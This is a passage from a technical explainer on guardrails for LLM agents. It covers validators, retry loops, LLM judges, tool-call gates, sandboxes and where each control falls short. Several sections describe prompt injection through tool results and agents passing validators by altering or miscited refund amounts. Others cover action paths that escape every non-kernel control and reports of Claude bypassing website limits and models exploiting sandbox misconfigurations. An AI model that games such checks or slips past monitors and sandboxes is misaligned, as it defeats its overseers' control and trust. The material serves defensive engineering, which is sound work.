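Because the solver looks for any possible continuation, a rule that requires a later call doesn't block the current one. Agent-C checks the rule again when the model tries to finish, and ends the run with an error if the required call still hasn't been made.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks with a simulated customer, played here by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote the benchmark's policies as Agent-C rules and compared Agent-C with agents that had no guardrail and with two other guardrails: AgentSpec, which checks proposed calls against written rules, and DynaGuard, an LLM judge. In the table, "compliance" is the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the policies, and "success" is the share in which it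 also completed the task.

| Model | Guardrail | Retail compliance | Retail success | Airline compliance | Airline success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
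| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Agent-C ensures full compliance by design as long as its rules capture the policy, so the success rates are more informative. Agent-C raised them for every model compared with no guardrail, though AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer pushed for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the request in 29% of runs without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C also made ordinary tasks slower, with Qwen3-32B taking an average of 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 without a guardrail.

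Agent-C got its results for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 without controlling generation, because their providers don't expose the probabilities of all tokens. Instead, it waits for a complete call, tests it and asks again if it fails, much as a gate does. On Qwen3-8B, Kamath and colleagues compared this method with stepping back during generation, and compliance was 100% with both. Stepping back raised success from 36.5% to 42.1% on retail tasks, and cut the model's output by up to 54%. For rules about tool calls, then, intervening during generation mainly saves money and helps the agent finish its task.

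The guarantee also depends on the information that the rules use. Agent-C assumes that no other program changes the data between the check and the call, which might not hold in a busy shop. Some policies require the customer's consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool, `action_confirmed`, to record it. A rule that uses this record can establish only that the agent reported consent, not that the customer gave it.

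### A valid field can hold a false value

Structured output wouldn't have prevented the 45.00 refund in the second failing run, because the amount fitted the schema. OpenAI says its own service has the same limitation, since a model can still get a step of a calculation wrong inside a valid object.

A developer can narrow the gap by rewriting the schema during the run to permit only amounts that the tools have returned. The same limit has to apply to the arguments of `issue_refund`, or the wrong payment can still go out. Each new list of amounts requires compiling a new grammar. With Anthropic's service, changing the output schema also discards the stored copy of the processed prompt, which makes the next call slower and more expensive. The mask would still permit any other amount in the order record, such as a delivery charge or the price of a second item.

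Forcing an answer into a schema can hide a problem. If `get_order` fails and the model has no price to report, an unconstrained model might write "unknown" in the `amount` field, which a validator would catch. A mask that accepts only numbers forces the model to write a number. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated, and may invent values as a result. It suggests prompting the model to return empty fields in such cases, which again relies on the model to follow an instruction.

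## The case for checking output afterwards and asking again

When a validator rejects an `amount` of "unknown", the harness can look up the order again or pass the case to a person. This avoids the invented figures that can result when a mask forces the model to output a number.

Supporters of validators consider them the most general kind of guardrail. A validator needs only the finished output, so it works with any model, including those whose providers hide token probabilities. It can also test anything a program can compute. A grammar can require `amount` to be a number, but a validator can also add up the customer's earlier refunds in the shop's database and compare the total with the price. Developers may be able to add these checks without changing the agent's code, as in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026), which puts them in a proxy, a separate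 program that inspects requests.

Validators also don't interfere with how the model generates text. Discarding invalid replies and repeating the same prompt avoids the distortion that masking caused in the earlier example of a conditional approval, but it takes extra calls. In that example, 42% of the model's replies were valid, so getting a valid one would take about 2.4 calls on average.

### The validate-and-retry loop

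For the refund agent's final decision, the loop could look like this:

```
for attempt in 1, 2, 3:
    reply  = model(prompt)
    errors = validate(reply, trace)
    if errors is empty: deliver(reply) and stop
    prompt = prompt + reply + errors
hand the case, with all three replies, to a person
```

In the first failing run, the validator would report an unknown field, `explanation`, and a missing field, `reason`. The model would receive this message along with its own reply and would have to change one word. Each retry is another model reply, so it counts towards the agent's 12 steps. To allow two retries, the shop has to ask for the decision by step 10.

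Retrying is only one possible response to a failed check. The table is based on Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the guide to a Python library of validators, and adds handover to a person as another response.

| Response | What the harness does | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | It sends the error message to the model and asks again. | The model renames `explanation`. |
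| Repair | Code corrects the output. | Code renames `explanation`. |
| Filter | It removes the faulty field and keeps the rest. | The customer gets a decision without a reason. |
| Refuse | It returns nothing. | The customer gets no decision. |
| Raise an exception | It stops and lets other code decide what to do. | A wrong field name leads to a retry, and a wrong amount goes to a person. |
| Log and continue | It records the failure and delivers the output anyway. | The email program can't find the reason. |
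| Hand to a person | It forwards the output and the trace. | A member of staff decides the case. |

Repair takes little compute but can hide a problem. If code changed 45.00 to 40.00 in the final object of the second failing run, the object would pass every check while the customer still had 45.00. Retries depend on a good error message. In Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*, a sample validator deletes swear words from the text before it composes its message, so for the reply "damn you!", the model would receive a message that " you!" contains toxic language.

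### DSPy Assertions and their replacement

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) made checking and retrying a programming construct. DSPy is a framework for programs that chain several model calls, and developers could attach a hard or a soft assertion to any of them. When an assertion failed, DSPy went back to the failing call and repeated it with the failed reply and an error message added to the prompt. If the output still failed after the last retry, a hard assertion (`Assert`) stopped the program with an error, while a soft one (`Suggest`) logged a warning and let the program continue.

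In one program, the model wrote two successive search queries to answer a question. One soft assertion required each query to have fewer than 100 characters, and another required it to differ from earlier queries. If the model repeated a query, DSPy prompted it again with the old query and an instruction to write a different one.

Singhvi and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tasks, using 500 test questions. The table compares the same programs with single attempts and with retries.

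| Task | Passing the check | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on two searches | Assertions passed: 66.2% → 88.0% | Correct answers: 41.6% → 43.0% |
| Long answers with citations | Citations faithful to the source: 78.8% → 90.8% | Contains the right answer: 60.2% → 60.4% |
| Quiz questions in JSON | Correct JSON: 37.6% → 98.8% | Valid questions: 30.5% → 70.5% |
| Tweets | No hashtags: 19.8% → 67.6% | Overall quality: 30.5% → 30.6% |

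The quiz and tweet prompts already contained every rule, so the gains came from the checks, not from better instructions. Retries helped most with the quizzes, where the check tests almost exactly what matters, because a program can't use a quiz in broken JSON. The tweets lost most of their hashtags but became less accurate. The share faithful to the source fell from 79.0% to 70.4%, and the share containing the right answer from 46.0% to 41.0%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the assertions conflicted, so that correcting one fault brought back another.

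The assertions also helped before deployment. DSPy can automatically collect worked examples for a prompt, and Singhvi and colleagues had it include failed attempts with their corrections. This raised tweet quality from 32.8% to 42.9% with no retries at run time.

DSPy no longer supports assertions. DSPy's *Output Refinement* lists two replacements, which version 2.6 introduced. `BestOfN` runs a call up to N times, scores each result with a function the developer writes, and returns the first one to reach a threshold. `Refine` does the same, but also has a model write advice for the next attempt after each failure. If no attempt reaches the threshold, `BestOfN` returns the highest-scoring one. A developer who wants the old hard assertion therefore has to test the result again and stop the program if it falls short.

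### Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails today

Guardrails AI lets the developer choose a response to failure for each validator. If the developer chooses none, the library logs the failure and delivers the output. In the company's example, a message containing a name and an email address fails a check for personal data and is delivered unchanged. For complex applications, the company recommends raising exceptions, so that the surrounding code can handle the failure differently depending on which validators failed. Streamed output allows only logging and exceptions, because the user may already have read the part that needs correcting.

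The library's validators are now ordinary packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. They are easy to install, but they add an outside dependency to the agent. An attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI on PyPI on May 11, 2026, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45758*.

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes five places where the company's NeMo Guardrails library can run a check: the user's message, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and the model's reply. The library also has an experimental engine that validates tool calls and their results with ordinary code and no extra model call. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, each call must name a declared tool and fit its schema, and each result must match an earlier call. The engine fails closed, meaning it blocks the request even when the check itself breaks.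 It returns a fixed apology instead of a specific error, so the developer's harness has to handle any retry.

These protections can stop working without anyone noticing. A typo in the name of a tool check makes the library fall back to its default engine, which doesn't run the check. The only sign is a warning in the log. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24 list fixes for two similar faults. The library had counted unreadable verdicts from a content-safety model as passes, and the server had reported a pass when the requested checks couldn't run. Developers should test every validator with an output that ought to fail.

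### From parsers to judges

Validators differ in cost and in how far a developer can trust their verdicts.

| Validator | Cost | Certainty | Question about a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Negligible | Exact | Is this one JSON object? |
| Rule in code | Negligible, plus any database lookup | Exact, for whatever the rule states | Does the amount match a cited result? |
| Small classifier | Often well under a second | Has an error rate, which varies with the kind of text | Is the reason polite? |
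| LLM judge | Another model call, often taking seconds | Has an error rate, which also varies with the wording of the question | Does the reason follow from the policy? |

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well rules and judges catch an agent's errors. Gecko simulates the agent's tools, so the agent can test and correct calls without real effects such as sending a payment. Rules caught every syntactic error in the arguments. Gecko uses a helper model to find errors of meaning, such as a company's name where a tool expects its stock-market symbol. The three models tested caught between 63% and 71% of these errors. A judge that assessed whole tasks accepted 12.5% of the failed attempts. Despite the missed errors, retrying in simulation raised GPT-4o's score on a tool-calling benchmark from 76.9% to 84.6%.

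Judging an agent against hundreds of rules takes a lot of computation when each call tests only one. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that needs less. Its verifier, VFM, has 4 billion parameters, reads the conversation once and reuses that work for every criterion. The criteria can't influence one another, so adding one doesn't change the verdict on the rest. For each criterion, VFM gives the probabilities that the agent met it, broke it or was not subject to it. On one graphics processor, it tested 1,000 criteria against a text of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds.

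Pitis and colleagues tested a version of VFM trained for the task on 543 conversations, each with about 14 rules. It caught 94.9% of the conversations that broke a rule, and 83.1% of its alarms were correct. Gemma 4, a judge with 26 billion parameters, caught only 88.8%, but 96.0% of its alarms were correct. The two worked best together, with VFM choosing the three rules most likely to have been broken and Gemma judging only those. On F1, a score that combines both rates, the pair reached 0.946, compared with 0.885 for VFM and 0.922 for Gemma.

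VFM did worse on 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits, where it passed 19% of the violations, mostly with at least 90% confidence. Sending uncertain cases to a person therefore helps little. VFM flagged at least one violation in 84.7% of the calls that contained one, and having a person review the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts would raise this only to 87.4%. GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the individual violations, compared with 75% for VFM, but 40% of GPT-5.4's alarms were false, compared with 18% of VFM's. Pitis and colleagues recommend their verifier for monitoring and escalation, but not for enforcement on its own.

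Developers can also apply the loop to tool calls before they run. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) does this with three guardrails. One checks the arguments, another checks whether the agent skipped a required tool, and the third checks for redundant or irrelevant calls. If any of them flags a problem, the agent can retry twice before the case goes to a person. Without guardrails, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 completed 429 of 580 tasks. The guardrails turned 30 of the 151 failures into successes and caused 2 of the successes to fail, which raised the success rate from 74% to 79%.

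That is a good trade-off, but the result has caveats. Naik and colleagues call the guardrails "rule-based", yet all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes them LLM judges. The same model graded the results, which may have biased the grades towards corrections it would have made itself. The guardrails also run only when the agent proposes a call, so they don't check whether it has finished too early. Missing calls made up 46% of Opus 4.5's failures in this set-up.

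### How much retries help

Suppose that each reply passes the check with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.9, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99% with two attempts and 99.9% with three. The average cost is also low. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives an average cost of (1 + c)/p model calls per step, assuming a perfect validator and unlimited retries, where c is the cost of one check relative to one model call. If a check costs half as much as a call, each step costs the equivalent of 1.67 calls on average at p = 0.9.

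One model's repeated failures have common causes, however, so they are not independent. On the second attempt, the customer's confusing message is still in the prompt and the model has the same weaknesses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on school maths problems with varying numbers. In one problem, about 82% of the failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each maths problem, and for many problems correct answers came up only rarely.

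In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 refund cases are easy and pass with probability 0.99, while the other 1,000 are hard and pass with probability 0.09. The average pass probability is still 0.9.

| Attempts allowed | Success if every case has p = 0.9 | Success with easy and hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 96.1% |

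The simple formula predicts 10 failures after three attempts, but there are about 754. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share hidden conditions, the formula gives an upper limit on success. It also suggests a test in which a developer runs each case k times and compares p^k with the share of cases in which every attempt passes. In the example, all three attempts pass in 87% of cases, compared with 73% if the attempts were independent. If the shop finds a gap like this, it should look for the hard cases before it pays for more retries.

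Adding an error message to the retry deliberately makes the new attempt depend on the previous one. The message can raise the chance of success by identifying the mistake, but it won't help if the mistake has a cause that rewording can't fix, such as an outdated order record. The harness then has to change something other than the prompt's wording, perhaps by fetching the record again or using a different model.

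### What the validator gets wrong

A reply can pass the validator and still be wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the validator catches 80% of them, 20 wrong answers still pass. If it also rejects 5% of the good answers, 45 good answers are rejected.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

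The validator catches 80 wrong answers and lets 20 through, so the share of delivered answers that are wrong falls from 10% to 2.3%. It also rejects 45 good answers, so if a person reviews every rejection, 36% of those reviews are unnecessary.

Retrying doesn't reduce the 2.3%. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are

ε/(1 − ε) × a/(1 − r),

where ε is the model's error rate, a is the share of wrong answers that the validator accepts and r is the share of good answers that it rejects. Here that is (0.1/0.9) × (0.2/0.95), or 20 to 855. The number of retries doesn't appear in the formula. Requiring each answer to pass two independent checks would square the second factor and cut the share of wrong answers to 0.5%. But two versions of the same judge tend to miss the same errors. Pitis and colleagues trained VFM three times with different random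 seeds, and all three versions missed the violations in 4 of the 37 insurance calls that contained any.

The outcome is worse when the rejected cases are harder than average. Suppose the model is still wrong half the time on the 80 cases that the validator rightly rejected. If the harness retries until the validator accepts, it gains 66 correct answers but lets through 14 wrong ones, in addition to the 20 that passed the first time.

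*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that an imperfect validator limits accuracy however many times the model tries. On two sets of programming tasks, weaker models were also more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the tests. When wrong answers were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10. The refund agent can safely retry several times after a parser error, because a parser never accepts a malformed object, but after a judge rejects an answer once or twice, the case should go to a person.

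### Passing the check without serving its purpose

Each error message gives the agent more information about the check. Suppose that in the second failing run, the validator reports that 45.00 appears in neither c1 nor c2. The shop would want the agent to escalate the overpayment. But the agent could instead change the amount in the final object to 40.00, even though the shop has already paid out 45.00. It could also look up another order that contains 45.00 and cite that. The validator would accept any of these answers.

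This can happen without the model intending to deceive. The harness keeps whichever reply passes, so retries select for passing, and quality improves only as far as the check measures it. The tweets without hashtags are one example. In Singhvi and colleagues' task with long answers, adding assertions to the program with worked examples in its prompt raised the share of faithful citations from 79.6% to 91.8%, but the share of answers containing the right fact fell from 56.4% to 55.4%.

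DSPy's `Refine` may strengthen this effect, because it passes the scoring function's code to the model that writes the advice. The sample function in the documentation gives full marks to any one-word answer, so a model that answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of Belgium would pass.

Developers can reduce the risk by using the error message to explain what the rule is for and remind the agent that escalating is an acceptable answer. They can also run a second check whose results never reach the model. If retries raise the pass rate on the first check but not on the second, the agent is only getting better at passing the first check.

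## The case for gating actions and confining the agent in a sandbox

In the second failing run, a validator that checks the final object runs too late to stop the payment of 45.00. Supporters of gates therefore put the check at step 3, after the model proposes the refund and before the payment service receives it. They argue that occasional errors in text are acceptable because someone can correct them, but a wrong payment or a deleted database may be permanent.

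He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, object to harnesses that treat a model's output as a command. In their example, an agent misjudges its situation and sends a well-formed `TerminateInstances` command to a critical database server. Their remedy comes from control engineering, where engineers use feedback to limit a controller's effects rather than rely on it to behave ideally. They argue that a model's output should be a proposal, which ordinary code compares with the true state of the system before anything runs. In their prototype for cloud servers, policy rules blocked 93% of the unsafe proposals. A second check, which compared each proposal with the model's stated justification, caught the other 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds.

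This approach doesn't depend on why the model went wrong. The same check stops a bad refund whether the model misread the order, forgot an instruction or followed one that an attacker had planted in a tool result.

### A gate for `issue_refund`

A gate is a function of the tool's name t, its arguments x and the current state s:

G(t, x, s) ∈ {allow, reject}.

The harness runs the tool only if the result is "allow". The state is whatever the gate can look up without asking the model, such as the shop's database, the trace and the identity of the customer who has logged in. A gate for the refund agent could look like this:

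```
def gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool in ("get_order", "get_policy"):
        return allow
    if tool != "issue_refund":
        return reject("There is no such tool.")

    order = state.database.order(args.order)
    limit = order.paid * state.policy.share(order) - order.refunded

    if order.customer != state.logged_in_customer:
        return reject("This order belongs to another customer.")
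    if not state.trace.has_result("get_order", args.order):
        return reject("Look up the order first.")
    if state.refund_pending(args.order):
        return reject("A refund for this order is already under way.")
    if not 0 < args.amount <= limit:
        return reject("The most you can refund is", limit)

    state.mark_refund_pending(args.order)
    return allow
```

For the headphones, `limit` is 40.00 × 1 − 0 = 40.00, so the gate rejects the refund of 45.00 and the agent can try again with the right amount. For the customer who has already had 15.00 back, the limit is 25.00, so the gate allows the refund that the semantic constraint wrongly rejects.

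The gate takes the price from the database, so nothing the customer writes can change it. But the gate can check only what the database records, so it would allow a full refund to a customer who had sent back an empty box.

### AgentSpec: rules with a trigger, a check and a response

A single function becomes hard to review when an agent has dozens of tools. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, divide the gate into short rules. A rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (one or more conditions, called predicates) and an enforcement (the response). In their example, an agent must ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. A similar rule for refunds would be:

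```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_exceeds_limit
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The predicates describe the violation, so the rule takes effect only when all of them are true. The developer writes each predicate as a Python function, which can use the user's request and the run so far. Apart from asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. A trigger can also be a change in the environment or the agent's attempt to finish.

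Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it proposed running Python code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. In 58 of the other cases, the code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for, and excluding those raises the figure to 91%. People then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless. An agent controlling a household robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous tasks in some categories without AgentSpec and none with it, though AgentSpec slightly reduced its performance on safe tasks. With AgentSpec, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds, while the coding agent's average run took 25 seconds.

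These results mainly show that the language can express the necessary rules, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. They also had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write rules from a few examples. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. Some were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, o1 banned pouring altogether, even to water a plant.

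### Sapien: a policy that follows the run

A shop can write the rules for a refund agent once, because the agent has only one job. Rules for a general assistant are harder to write in advance, because whether an action is right depends on the request. Sending money is correct if the user asked for a refund to a friend, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) describe a gate that uses an LLM to write a new policy for each request. The LLM is given only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker who plants instructions in an email or on a web page can't influence it before the agent starts work.

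A Sapien policy is a regular expression whose units are tool calls instead of characters. For the request "Refund order A17", it could be:

```
(get_order(order="A17")@order || get_policy+) .
    issue_refund(order="A17", amount=PREDICATE(within_price))

def within_price(amount):
    return 0 < amount <= order.result["paid"]
```

The `||` lets the agent make the two kinds of lookup in any order, `+` allows repeated calls and `.` means "followed by". `@order` stores the call and its result for later predicates. The policy therefore rejects a second refund and any refund that comes before the lookups, is for another order or exceeds the price in the record. The agent may stop at any point, so it can still deny the request.

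Sapien enforces the policy by compiling it into an automaton, much as constrained decoding compiles a schema. Unlike constrained decoding, it must track stored results as well as its position in the automaton. Sometimes a call fits two parts of a policy. If the user asks the agent to forward one email and answer another, an inbox search could belong to either task. Sapien keeps both interpretations until a later call fits only one.

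Ordinary code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, a predicate can send a narrow yes/no question to an LLM judge, which receives only the two texts. Instructions hidden in the document might still make the judge answer wrongly, but its answer can only add a restriction. If the policy permits one email to Alice, a wrong answer can't change the recipient or permit a second email.

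The user may also delegate part of the request to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The policy then allows the agent to fetch the list, and the LLM writes the rest of the policy from its contents. Anyone who can edit the list can influence that part of the policy, just as they could influence a person who followed the list.

Most security tests plant an attack in a tool result and count how often the agent obeys, so the result depends on both the gate and the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues tested whether a policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, that every LLM judge answered yes, and that any part of the policy written from text an attacker could edit would allow everything. They checked whether the policy ruled out a tool that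 the attack needed, replayed known attacks, and had a model search for new ones. They settled the remaining cases by hand. The table gives the share of attacks that each policy ruled out. An allowlist is a list of the tools permitted for the task.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: 97 short tasks, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon: 108 long tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
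| Toolathlon: 20 of these tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Sapien's advantage is larger on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task needs, so an allowlist has to permit those tools. More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on meaning. For example, one attacker wanted to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. A rule about which file the agent may write can't distinguish the true summary from the false one.

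Writing a policy took 148 seconds per task on average on Toolathlon, while the checks in ordinary code took less than a millisecond each. The shop could avoid most of this delay by writing the policy once and filling in the order number. But it would still need another way to make the agent decide, because Sapien can only forbid calls. As Tiffany and colleagues point out, an attack that persuades the agent to stop working involves no forbidden call, so the gate does not block it.

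### LEANGUARD: a gate with a proof

A gate is a program, so it can have bugs. If a database lookup fails and returns an empty list of earlier refunds, a careless gate would treat the customer as having had no refund and allow another. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues published a gate that rules out this kind of mistake (*LEANGUARD*, November 2026). They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also write mathematical proofs for the computer to check.

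A LEANGUARD policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. If p₁ to pₖ are the permits that apply to a call, r₁ to rₘ the requirements and f₁ to fₙ the prohibitions, then

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ) ∧ E,

where E means that every relevant rule could read its data without an error. At least one permit must hold, along with every requirement, and no prohibition may apply. For a refund, the permit could be that `issue_refund` is one of the agent's tools, and one requirement could be that the customer owns the order. Rules can also refer to the past. `ONCE` means that something happened earlier, `PREVIOUS` that it happened at the last relevant event, and `SINCE` that a condition has held ever since some event.

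Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the policy as defined in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Lean checks this proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so it doesn't slow down individual calls. The specification could still contain errors, as Hoare cautioned, because an LLM drafted the 45 rules for the experiments from a benchmark's written policies and people then corrected them.

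LEANGUARD also takes evidence of the customer's agreement from a confirmation screen outside the agent, whereas in Agent-C the agent itself recorded it. LEANGUARD ties each agreement to one exact call and accepts it only once. It also records each permitted call before the tool runs, and `mark_refund_pending` in the refund gate copies this idea. If the payment service times out, the customer may already have the money, and a gate that recorded only successful payments would let the agent try again and perhaps pay twice.

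Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the gate they made none, because it is designed to block such calls. For a more independent test, an LLM judge compared the runs with the written policies, though it made some mistakes. It reported violations in 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% of runs with the version of the gate that explains its rejections.

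On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate of malicious instructions given directly to the agent fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. This overstates the benefit, because the agents were only allowed to read data, which also made many legitimate tasks impossible. The telecom tasks give a fairer comparison because they rarely required changes to data. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

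Lean can also search for a permitted call close to the rejected one. After the τ²-bench runs, Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 calls that LEANGUARD had rejected because of a wrong argument. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds, and proved each one admissible. In 64 cases, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method.

The 289 attacks that still succeeded on DTap expose a weakness in separating text from actions. LEANGUARD allowed no data changes in any of them. The harm was in the replies, such as a false bill amount or a request for the customer's card details under a pretext. The refund agent could similarly pay 40.00 and then promise 45.00 in its final object. The shop can have the agent submit its decision through a tool so that the gate also checks the promise, but the gate then has to judge text and faces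 the same difficulties as any other validator.

### What a sandbox restricts

A gate checks only the calls that reach it, and an agent that can run code has other ways to act. Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, points out that an agent on a laptop can typically access everything its user can, often including the whole network, the files and the credentials in memory.

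A sandbox takes most of this access away. It relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or a network connection. The kernel prevents the agent's process from seeing or altering other programs, including the harness and the gate. Any program the agent starts gets the same restrictions. A file allowlist names the folders the process may read or write, and a network allowlist names the addresses it may contact. Credentials stay in a separate program outside the sandbox. The agent sends that program a request without a key, and the program adds the key only after the gate approves the request.

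Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a Python interpreter to add up the items in large orders. If the key to the payment service were in the same process, one line of Python could bypass the gate by sending a refund without calling `issue_refund`. If the shop keeps the key outside that process and leaves the payment service off the network allowlist, the agent can pay only through `issue_refund`. In Weng and colleagues' terms, the ban on other payments is then "capability-bound".

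A sandbox can support all three constraints, but it doesn't understand what the agent is doing.

| Constraint | What the sandbox can do | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The agent can write to only one output file, and a program outside the sandbox accepts the file only if it fits the schema. | Whether the `reason` is true |
| Semantic | The harness keeps the log of tool results outside the sandbox, so the agent can't change the recorded price to 45.00. | Whether the cited record justifies the refund |
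| Behavioural | The kernel ends the process at a time limit, and the outside program accepts only one output file. | Which decision to deliver if the process ends without one |

The restrictions also have to be set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of the company's recent tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used its sandbox software, the company found no case of a model breaking out to reach external resources. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none compromised an outside system. Anthropic has also added a classifier that looks for escape attempts. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

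Test runs need to be confined because they can have real effects. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Which actions reach the check

These gates' guarantees all hold only if every action with consequences passes through the gates. In *guardscope* (November 2026), Toyoda, Leung and U examined how far this is true of the controls that companies use. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can act, including calling a remote tool server, starting a program, opening a network connection and scheduling a task to run later. They then worked out which paths a control can check from each position in the system.

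| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its remote tool servers | 1 | The content of each request |
| Gateway for remote and local tool servers, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | The content of each request |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | The tool's name, its arguments and the session |
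| The kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of processes |

Most of the products they classified are in positions with narrow coverage. Five paths escape every control outside the kernel, even when those controls are combined. For example, a program that keeps running after its tool call returns can act later without another check. The kernel has the widest coverage but the least information about what an action means. It can detect that a process opened a file, but not which tool or customer's request was responsible.

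To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues built software that replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness without a model. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happens, so the test doesn't rely on the control's own log. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials. A set-up with both the harness's permission checks and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other actions. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked none of the tool calls and seven of the other eight actions, missing one network message of a type it doesn't cover. By these counts, combining ActPlane with the first set-up would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

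The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 are untested. An action also counted as "checked" if a control examined it, even if the control made the wrong decision. Still, the test shows that a complete log of tool calls can omit more than half of what an agent does. In the version with a gateway and a network block, the block stopped both direct network connections, which the gateway alone had missed.

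The simplest way to gate more of an agent's actions is to give it fewer ways to act. Without the Python interpreter, the refund agent's model can act only by proposing a call to one of its three tools, and the harness sends every call through the gate. Narrow tools are also easier to gate. Tiffany and colleagues note that a payment tool's effect is clear from its arguments, whereas a gate would have to analyse a whole program to predict the effect of a tool that runs arbitrary Python. The shop could therefore replace the interpreter with a tool that only adds up prices.

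## Does enforcing a format make the answers worse?

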